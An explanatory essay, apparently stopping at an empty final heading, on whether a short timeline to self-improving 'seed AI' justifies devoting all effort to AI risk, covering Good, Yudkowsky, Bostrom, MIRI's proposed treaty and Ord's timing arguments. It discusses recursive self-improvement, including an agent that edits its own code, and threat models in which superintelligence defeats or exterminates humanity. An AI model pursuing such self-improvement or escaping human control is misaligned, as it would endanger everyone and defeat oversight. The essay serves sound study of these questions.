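# Does a short timeline to seed AI justify putting all effort into AI risk now?

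## What the question asks

Seed AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that can redesign itself to become more capable and use the gain to redesign itself again. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". He wrote this for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Around 2000 he belonged to a loose movement of Singularitarians, who worked to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence and to make it turn out well. Many of them held that seed AI might be only years away and that little else mattered as much. Yudkowsky had turned this view into a programme called *The Plan to Singularity*. Others who take seed AI seriously think that making it safe will take decades, or that most of the work should wait until it is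 clearer what the technology will look like. They disagree partly about dates, but much of the disagreement would remain even if they all accepted the same date.

### Good's argument

The idea is older than the term. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good's 1959 description of a mechanism for it. Later writers quote the version in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".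 He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Much of the argument depends on one step, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out. A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one better than the best machine people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes how this step repeats, with one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better at AI research than its predecessor.

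This establishes that there would be a next step, but not how large it would be or how long it would take. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 points to an AI's research ability, on some scale, that each gain makes the next one possible, and that every round takes equally long. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If the gains are all the same size, ability rises by 10 points every round. If each gain is 1.5 times the size of the one before, the gains run 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, and after ten rounds the total has passed 1,000. All three cases are recursive self-improvement, the process in which each improvement to an AI raises its ability to make the next one. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability. "Foom" is a narrower case still,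 in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" in the same broad way, for gains that explode, gains that only multiply the pace of progress, and gains that fizzle out.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that which case occurs depends on two opposing pressures. Each advance makes AIs better at finding more, but the easiest advances come first, so the remaining ones are harder.

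### An AI that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a modest working example. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that searches for changes to itself that it can prove are improvements. The Darwin version replaces proof with testing. It starts from a coding agent, a program built around a language model that can read, write and run code. The agent can edit code, including its own. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent creates a new agent by adding a suggested feature, such as a better way of searching long files, to its own code. Coding tests then show whether the new agent does better than its parent. If it does, it should also be better at the next round of editing, because editing an agent is a coding task.

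The language model is frozen, so the agent can improve its tools and working methods but not the network that supplies most of its ability. It also cannot change the procedure that picks the parent agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor, makes edits better informed by comparing related agents, whereas earlier systems based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. The edits are still to the agent's source code.

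Whether any of this counts as seed AI depends partly on where one draws the line. *ReSI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes between self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better at optimising the versions after it. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows some recursive self-improvement, within the limits of its frozen model. It roughly meets the literal definition of seed AI but falls far short of what the Singularitarians had in mind.

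They mostly pictured a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's feedback process could instead run through a whole research operation, with AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing hardware, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Most current work takes this wider view and examines how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D).

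### When, how fast, and how much effort

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level, and a "short" timeline puts much of the probability within a few years. The choice of level matters a great deal. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Anthropic also reports that in August AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a kind of seed AI has arrived, if one requires only that AI write the code and the other requires it to do the whole job.

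Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which is a separate question from when that begins. Yudkowsky contrasted a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, with a hard takeoff of weeks or hours, and thought an ultrarapid one was the most likely. An early start does not guarantee a hard takeoff. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), runaway improvement starts when a gain in research ability yields enough extra productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. That point is not tied to a particular level of intelligence, so an AI that begins improving itself in 2027 could progress more slowly than one that begins in 2060. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating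 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on whether an explosion is possible at all.

A date or speed for seed AI doesn't settle how much effort it deserves. In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That was a fairly short timeline by the standards of the time, yet his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, but they still argued for work on its risks because the stakes were so large and the date so uncertain.

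### From "more" to "all"

Weighing effort requires the concept of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that controls a city's traffic puts a few million lives at stake, while a transhuman AI puts billions at stake. On strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the transhuman AI therefore matters as much as a certainty of the traffic controller. He does not endorse the strict arithmetic, but he still concludes that planners should consider stakes as well as probabilities.

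Marginal value is the good that one more unit of money or work does, given what people are already spending. If nine nurses at a clinic treat 360 patients a day and a tenth would raise the total to 370, the marginal value of the tenth nurse is 10 patients, even though the average is near 40. The clinic also shows diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra unit of effort to achieve less than the one before. A search party is a simpler example, since the twentieth person looking for a lost ring mostly walks over ground that somebody has already covered. (The same tendency turns up twice in this subject. In AI research it slows self-improvement, and in work on AI risk it lowers the value of adding people.)

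Neglectedness is how little effort a problem is receiving from others. If two diseases are equally harmful and tractable, but one has a thousand researchers and the other has five, a new researcher would do more good working on the second. A possible arrival date can also be neglected. If nearly everyone is preparing for AI to arrive in 2045, few are ready for it to arrive in 2029. Leverage is the expected impact of a given effort if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. Suppose a year of one person's work would cut the chance of catastrophe by two in a million if AI arrives in 2030, and by one in a million if it arrives in 2050. Leverage is then twice as high for 2030. But if AI is three times as likely to arrive in 2050 as in 2030, the later date still accounts for more of the work's expected good.

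With these terms, the argument for exclusive focus looks like this:

1. Seed AI may come soon.
2. Its effects would be decisive and irreversible.
3. Work done now can change those effects for the better.
4. Even the last unit of effort does more good here than it would do anywhere else.

Therefore, all effort should go to seed AI.

The claim that seed AI may come soon requires only a substantial probability that it will. The claim that its effects would be decisive depends on an intelligence explosion or some other route to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If self-improvement stalls, there may be time to repair mistakes. Work done now might make no difference, either because it is too early to know what would help or because it is already too late.

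Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without premise 4. Suppose a foundation has ten equal grants to make. Its first grant for AI risk does 100 units of good, the second 90, the third 80, and so on down to 10 for the tenth. Each vaccine grant does 45. The first AI grant does more than twice as much good as a vaccine grant, perhaps because seed AI is near, decisive and open to influence. But the seventh AI grant does only 40, so six grants for AI and four for vaccines do 630 units of good, while ten for AI do 550. The first three premises justify giving AI risk more than if they were false, and perhaps more than it gets now. Giving it all ten grants is justified only if the tenth AI grant would also do more good than the first vaccine grant.

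A defender of exclusive focus can reply that the numbers favor vaccines far too much, because if the whole future is at stake, the returns to AI work might fall by a factor of a thousand and still exceed those of anything else. This reply is serious and may be right, but it is an argument for premise 4, which the size of the stakes alone doesn't establish. The value of the last grant is the stakes multiplied by the change in probability that the grant produces. If the tenth grant pays for work that duplicates the ninth, that change may be close to zero, and multiplying it by very large stakes could give a value of almost any size.

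### All of what, and whose

"All effort" could mean working on AI instead of other causes, such as pandemics, poverty or nuclear war, or it could mean preparing for AI to arrive early instead of late. A short timeline bears on the two differently. A foundation could spend its whole budget on AI but put most of it into training researchers who will be at their best in twenty years, which is total focus in the first sense and nearly the opposite in the second. Another could give AI a twentieth of its budget and spend all of that on preparing for the next three years. If there is a 30% chance of seed AI within five years, there is still a 70% chance that it comes later or never. Someone who prepares only for the early date is betting that the early cases offer enough extra leverage, or are neglected enough, to make up for being less likely.

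Whether "all" is reasonable also depends on who is deciding. For one person it often is, because a single career is too small a share of the total effort on AI risk to change the returns much, and specialists usually achieve more than people who divide their time between unrelated problems. Premise 4 then requires little more than that AI be the best use of that person's working life. A large funder's own spending can use up the best opportunities, so that each further dollar achieves less, as with the ten grants. In a research field such as AI safety, people have mostly chosen their cause already, and the remaining question is how to divide them between methods that could help within two years and theories that might take twenty.

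A society cannot put literally all its effort into AI risk, since somebody has to grow food and run hospitals, and AI researchers depend on both. The serious version of the question is whether a society should devote all its spare capacity to AI risk, including research budgets, philanthropic money and legislators' time. Even then, premise 4 is much harder to satisfy for a society than for an individual, because the last unit of a whole society's effort comes after an enormous amount of earlier effort on the same problem. A young researcher can therefore be right to drop everything for AI risk while a government would be wrong to do so, even if they agree about when seed AI will arrive.

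## The case for putting everything into seed AI now

The Singularitarians addressed individuals more than governments. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky reserved the name for people who acted on their belief that a superintelligence was coming. The commitment was personal, and a Singularitarian would carry on even if all the others died. One of his own reasons was that 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped that a superintelligence could end poverty, pain and ageing for good.

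### A race against nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000 he also published *The Plan to Singularity*, a programme for building seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He wrote that these were not the most likely dates. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future. His message announcing it, *SITE* (2000), gave 2010 as the target, assuming work started soon. That year was the deadline for building seed AI before a more destructive technology arrived.

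That technology was molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Yudkowsky expected militaries to race to weaponize it, then fight a short global war that might kill everyone. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He initially put the midpoint for nanotechnology at 2012, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. If nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He thought a determined effort could close this gap because AI was easy enough to fund and speed up, but that uploading was too far behind.

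This was an argument for haste even if haste was dangerous. Suppose, with numbers that are not Yudkowsky's, that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving nanotechnology without help, and that a hurriedly built superintelligence has a 30% chance of turning out well. Rushing then triples the chance of survival, although it will probably still end in disaster. If the chance of surviving nanotechnology without help is 80%, rushing cuts the chance of survival by more than half. The case for rushing therefore depends almost entirely on how bad the default is. Yudkowsky thought that the default was the destruction of the world, and he concluded that people could not be picky about what kind of Singularity they got.

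Yudkowsky opposed the obvious alternative, slowing nanotechnology down, for several reasons. A ban in the industrial democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. People who feared AI more than nanotechnology could try to ban AI in the same way, and a public frightened of one technology would soon want to regulate the other. He also doubted that he knew better than the people developing nanotechnology. Even a successful delay would only postpone the choice, since somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. In the meantime, people now living would die of old age.

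Yudkowsky asked for very little money. He guessed that about $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years. The first steps were an open-source AI architecture and a new programming language, which he hoped would grow into an industry selling tools that help people write software. He thought unrestricted donations should go first to projects on the direct path to seed AI, while less essential research, such as some projects in cognitive science, should rely on grants that could not have funded the direct path anyway. This comes close to premise 4, that even the last unit of effort does more good here than anywhere else. The premise was much easier to satisfy with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars and almost nobody else working on the problem than it would be for a large foundation today.

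The plan still had a fallback. If nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky wanted space colonies to keep some people alive, and a seed AI designed in advance to run on the enormously faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He also disliked heroic overwork. He thought a plan that required people to work at 50% of their maximum was solid, but one that required 90% left no slack for the unexpected. Putting everything into seed AI meant giving it first claim on free resources, while still leaving people time off.

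### From speed to safety

The plan contained little about making the AI benevolent. In a 2001 revision of his principles, Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that a superintelligence would also be highly ethical. If so, safety would need little separate work. He was even willing to consider that people might share the goal of creating a superintelligence that exterminated humanity, reasoning that dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

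Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Singularity Institute, which he founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, already had the stated mission of creating a "Friendly" self-improving AI. Within weeks he made his first major revision to the plan and marked large parts of it as obsolete, but mainly because the task now looked easier: he thought a small private team could build seed AI without first creating an industry.

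Yudkowsky turned more fully to safety in 2001 with *Creating Friendly AI*, which used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances. He wanted AI designers to be cautious in the way bridge engineers are. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. For AI, the engineer's caution means assuming that takeoff lasts hours, that nobody can shut the AI down, and that the first version must contain no irrecoverable mistakes. If these assumptions are true, the safety work has to be finished before takeoff begins.

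Yudkowsky still wanted seed AI soon, and he had a new argument for it. Faster computers make AI easier to build because brute force can replace insight, but they don't obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one. He believed that in 2001 it took more genius to build AI at all than to make it Friendly, so whoever managed the first could probably manage the second. As computing power grew, building AI would take less genius, until people who had no idea how to make it Friendly could build it, perhaps even by accident. He concluded that the safest time to build a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became fast enough. He also thought AI was the problem to solve first, because safe AI would protect people from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would protect them from AI.

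He expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. Someone who put everything into the Institute's programme in 2001 would therefore have contributed mostly to progress towards seed AI, and only partly to work on its risks.

He considered giving up AI altogether practically impossible. Computers would keep improving, so AI would come within reach of uncooperative states, then smaller factions and eventually a lone hacker. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before he believed that anyone could halt progress in computing worldwide. He preferred to speed up whichever technology seemed safest, because each supporter of that policy does a little good, while a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it wins enough political power.

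By 2010 the deadline was gone. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the Institute did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen, and they did not describe a race against nanotechnology. They still thought that the first AI with humanlike research ability might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safeguards. If so, the safeguards have to be ready beforehand, and nobody knows how long that leaves. This is a reason to start early, but not to build seed AI quickly or to bet on a particular year. They recommended work whose benefits compound over time, including theories of how an AI could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself, research on emulating human brains, models of AI risk, and better forecasting and international cooperation. A group that expected seed AI within three years would be unlikely to choose this programme. They also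 accepted that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, which is a reason to leave some of the work for later.

### From stakes to priority

None of this yet explains why AI should come before everything else. The most influential argument for that kind of priority is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), although it concerns existential risk in general. Bostrom began by estimating how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. This gives 10²³ people at a time, so if a life lasts about a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were simulated on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

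Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, although the argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could speed up or delay settling them by years or decades at most. If a good future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable throughout, losing its first 10 million years removes 1% of its value. Raising the probability of that future by one percentage point gains as much. Bostrom therefore held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and that for standard utilitarians reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

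Someone who already thinks that seed AI will decide humanity's future needs little further argument to prioritise AI risk. Suppose a year's work reduces the chance that seed AI destroys everything by one in a trillion. If 10²³ lives are at stake, which is only a century's worth, that work saves 100 billion lives in expectation. No hospital or vaccine programme could match this if its effects ended with the people it treated.

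The calculation assumes, as Bostrom stated, that each additional happy life is a gain, however many there are already, and that a life in a million years matters as much as one today. He thought his argument could survive some relaxing of both assumptions. Many people instead care about those who exist now or will exist anyway, and don't count it as a loss if someone is never born. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people, if nobody alive now could expect to share in the distant future. That would make existential risk very important but "not completely dominating", in roughly the same range as poverty and disease. But he added that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from radical life extension, and that it would be overconfident to give this less than a 1% chance. In that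 case, people now living would gain enormously from survival, but also from speed, because many of them will die if the technology comes late. Yudkowsky had made much the same point when he wrote that he wanted his four grandparents to live to see the Singularity.

There is also a gap between Bostrom's conclusion and exclusive focus on AI. As with the ten grants, the size of the stakes does not settle how much the last unit of effort changes the odds. Multiplying by 10²³ makes a tiny improvement look enormous, and it does exactly the same to a tiny mistake. If a research grant is as likely to hasten a dangerous AI as to make it safer, by the same amount, its expected value on this reckoning is zero. Ordinary causes can affect existential risk as well, for example when better public health makes a country more stable and more willing to cooperate. (The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the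 starting point, arguing that calculations like these greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk.)

### A halt instead of a race

Bostrom's argument makes it seem that we would lose very little by delaying, and Yudkowsky now wants delay. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they say the title does not express complete certainty, though they think extinction is overwhelmingly the more likely outcome. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on open questions about how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen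 before the first superhuman AI arrives.

Their claim about timing is more cautious than the one in the 2000 plan. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, another page on the site, they write that time is "plausibly short". The heads of AI companies had spoken of AI researchers outperforming humans within one to four years, and the two authors hope this is wrong but do not know that it is. They argue that people worried about superintelligence should say so directly instead of campaigning on deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism, which they accept are real problems, because the remedies for those overlap only slightly with what would stop superintelligence. This is an argument for exclusive focus within AI policy, and it has little bearing on whether work on other causes, such as vaccines, should stop.

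They want a treaty that would forbid every party to develop superintelligence. They offer *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, because they are not experts in international law. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, *Article I* of the draft also forbids work that materially advances towards it. MIRI's technical governance team has worked out how this might operate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than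 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these make AIs more capable for the same number of operations. MIRI continued to promote the proposal in 2026, and according to its *Summary* (2026) it modelled the opening article on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some of Yudkowsky's earlier objections to a ban still apply. In 2001 he expected AI to come within reach of a lone hacker, and in 2010 he and his colleagues thought the benefits of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Frontier AI turned out to need thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can count chips. His estimate of the safety problem also changed. He once thought solving it would take a small part of a project's effort, while Scher and colleagues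 write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A ban that is very hard to achieve may still be the best option if the alternative is almost certain to fail. But algorithms continue to improve, so a lone hacker may eventually need far fewer chips, and the proposed limits on research are much harder to verify than limits on hardware.

The old urgency survives most clearly in the timing of the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI hardware will have spread too widely to track, or that AI will have begun to speed up its own development. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Yet the halt might last for decades, and they admit that the political will for it does not exist. A treaty that long needs inspectors, laboratories that study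 alignment under the ban, and several generations of officials who still understand why it exists. Someone who put all their effort into the next three years might help get it signed but leave nobody to run it. Even on Yudkowsky and Soares's own view, then, a short timeline justifies an all-out effort now for only part of the work.

How much value the halt would lose depends on one's ethics. By the billion-year calculation above, a 50-year delay loses one twenty-millionth of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by even that much. But at 150,000 deaths a day, about 2.7 billion people would die during the delay, and a safe superintelligence might have saved some of them. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would need a much larger reduction in risk to accept the delay.

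*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the book's central thesis from two further claims that the policy requires: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that it has to come now. It judges that the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for its thesis, which seems right. A donor could therefore accept that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still doubt that the last available dollar should go to a treaty campaign.

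### The missed dates

The target years of 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI. This was a failed plan rather than a false forecast. The plan also called for a programming language. According to Timelines, the Institute launched that project in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

The forecasts behind the targets did badly. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and nobody has built the self-copying molecular machines he had in mind. His date of 2020 for AI has also passed, though he will have been wrong by years rather than generations if the AIs that now do part of AI research soon do all of it.

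Such a miss should lower confidence in the method that produced it. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that Yudkowsky's 95% ranges are reliable and that they are nearly worthless, with the technology arriving within them only 20% of the time. A reliable range misses 5% of the time and a nearly worthless one 80% of the time, so one miss lowers the probability that the ranges are reliable from 50% to about 6%. These starting figures are invented, but any reasonable ones would also lower that probability. The miss counts most against forecasts made in a similar way, by adjusting experts' guesses in response to news of breakthroughs, and less against forecasts based on measured trends in what AI can do.

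A warning that time is "plausibly short" is harder to score, because it can be repeated every year without being refuted. The record still limits how strong such a warning could reasonably have been. If the chance of seed AI had been 10% in every year from 2000 to 2025, the chance of all 26 years passing without it would have been only about one in fifteen. At 1% a year, that outcome would have been likely. Anyone who thinks the annual chance is high now therefore has to explain what has changed since the years when it must have been low. The obvious candidate is the progress of AI since about 2020.

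Nobody built a seed AI by 2010, but that doesn't bear on the separate claim that seed AI would be decisive if it came. The failure is just as likely if seed AI would transform everything as if it would fizzle out. The missed dates do weaken an idea that often accompanies this claim, that a small team with a few good insights could build a seed AI cheaply. If that idea is true, it is easier to believe in foom, which the economist Robin Hanson has long argued against. But an intelligence explosion inside a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips could be decisive too.

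The failure of the nanotechnology forecast weakened the case for haste the most. Without a war expected in about 2010, there was no reason to accept whatever kind of superintelligence could be ready first. A donor who had put everything into *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000 would have paid to speed up a technology that the plan's author now wants an international treaty to stop.

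## The case for work that spans decades

That donor could not have known in January 2000 that nanotechnology would stall or that Yudkowsky would change his mind. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks such misfortunes are a normal drawback of working on a danger long before it arrives. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he describes five effects that make an hour of work more valuable at some times than at others.

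### When an hour of work is worth most

Nearsightedness is a reason to work later, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk mattered more, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

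Course setting, which means checking and changing the direction of a larger effort, is more useful when done early. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one existential risk when it should be training people who can work on several. If it trains 50 people a year, someone who spots the mistake after two years redirects 400 more careers over a decade than someone who spots it at the end.

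Efforts by people and organisations to improve themselves are also more valuable early. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, because there is more time to use it. The same goes for political influence and changes that make an organisation less likely to collapse.

Growth favors early work too, because it compounds. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation buys twice as much labour after about 23 years. Ord thinks movement building can do far better, and that an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. But the gain depends on how much time is left. A movement that grows by 20% a year is only 2.5 times as large after five years, but almost 100 times as large after 25. Growth also slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and Ord warns that growing too quickly can change a movement's values or break it apart.

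Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to do in order. Builders can't start the second floor of a skyscraper before they finish the first. If making seed AI safe takes eight consecutive research steps of two years each, the work takes 16 years, and a society that starts five years before the deadline can't finish in time by hiring more people. This is a reason to start early, and unlike the other three, it applies to direct research on the risk. Ord is least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most, and starting early increases the danger of working on the wrong problem.

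Ord guessed that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses use the same baseline, an hour of work on growth could be worth more than a hundred hours of early research. He measured neither figure. He recommended focusing more on direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and leaving more of the direct research for the decades after that.

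Ord allowed for some early research, to find out whether a risk is real or to give a new field academic credibility. A reader commenting on the Global Priorities Project's copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum added that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord later added a note crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason for early research, which is that it hedges against the risk arriving sooner than expected.

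The recommendation also depended on the forecasts of the time. Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years from 2014. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, and the decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024. By his reasoning, direct research deserves a larger share of the effort today than it did in 2014, because the problem is easier to see and growth has less time to compound.

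### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which argues that people should spread their probability over many years instead of holding short or long timelines. Well-informed people have long disagreed about the date, and someone who is sure of a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost always wrong. Many forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI begins to improve itself very soon, yet he allows a 10% chance that AI will take more than about 25 years to match top experts at nearly all mental work.

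This doesn't let governments choose whichever date suits them. Ord compares a minister who does so with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't until events are under way.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Betting on early arrival goes further and neglects what would help if AI came late. Suppose an organisation with 100 staff thinks there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Assigning 35 people to that possibility would be a hedge, and assigning 95 would be a bet. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may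 have started betting, although he admits that it is hard to see everything they are doing. One reply to *Broad Timelines* disagrees, arguing that too few of them are trying to delay AI and that much of their other research assumes there will be plenty of time.

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies, technologies and politicians will probably be much the same as now. If it arrives in 2035, different companies may lead, China may have built a strong domestic chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. A safety method designed in early 2017 for the AI of that time might be useless now. He therefore wants people to put less weight on plans that depend on details of today's world, and to avoid claims that would discredit them if transformative AI came late.

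### A book that takes five years

Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AI might arrive too soon for it to matter. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another. A book needs about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 1 in 5. A new book would therefore have about an 80% chance of being in time, and would keep about that share of the value it would have if there were no deadline.

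If the book would otherwise do 100 units of good, a 20% chance that AI arrives first lowers its expected value to 80, so a quick project has to do more than 80 to be the better choice. If the chance that AI arrives first is *p*, a slow project keeps a fraction 1 − *p* of its value. It is the better choice if it is more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as good as the quick one, assuming the quick one is sure to finish in time. This threshold is 1.25 when *p* is 20%, 2 when it is 50%, and 10 when it is 90%. A short timeline therefore makes most slow projects a bad choice only if it is also held with confidence. Another reply to Ord gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If that is the deadline that matters, a book is still the better choice if it is more than twice as good as the alternative, and Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better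 than their second best.

The calculation somewhat overstates the book's value. It counts the full value whether AI arrives in six years or 60, but a book that has been out for only a year has influenced fewer people. If there is also a 20% chance that AI arrives between the fifth and tenth years, and the book achieves half its potential in that case, its expected value falls from 80 to 70.

Ord adds a qualification that can matter more. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which boosts the value of direct work on them now. If this makes quick work worth 1.5 times as much, the book has to be almost 1.9 times as good as quick work without the boost. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

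Toby Ord, interviewed by Rob Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), warns against choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. An author whose book comes out too late will regret writing it, but that doesn't mean writing it was a bad decision.

### Fields, institutions and people

Many other kinds of work take several years to produce results. Ord lists founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, doing foundational research, finishing a PhD, changing careers, rising through a government department, and training students in AI safety or governance. Most of these would achieve less than quicker work over the next three years, but some could achieve far more over 15 years.

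Ord's own example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities. It has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years, and he thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also describes meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are eager for their help.

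These success stories come from someone who took part in one of them, and organisations that folded after two years get little attention. But a few very large successes can make up for many failures. If nine out of ten new organisations achieve nothing and the tenth achieves a thousand times as much as its founder would have alone, the average is still a hundred times what a founder would have achieved alone. The AI governance example also helps the case for long projects even if AI arrives soon. Someone who was certain in 2016 that AI would transform the world by 2020 would have advised Dafoe against that work, and had he listened, governments would have fewer experts to call on now.

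The reply that gives early automation a 50% chance raises a harder problem for Ord. Its author expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI comes early. If so, focusing on early dates sacrifices little. This seems right for some work, such as improving security at AI companies. It is less convincing for methods that depend on how today's AIs are built, which may become as outdated as methods from 2017.

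### Erdil's slower forecast

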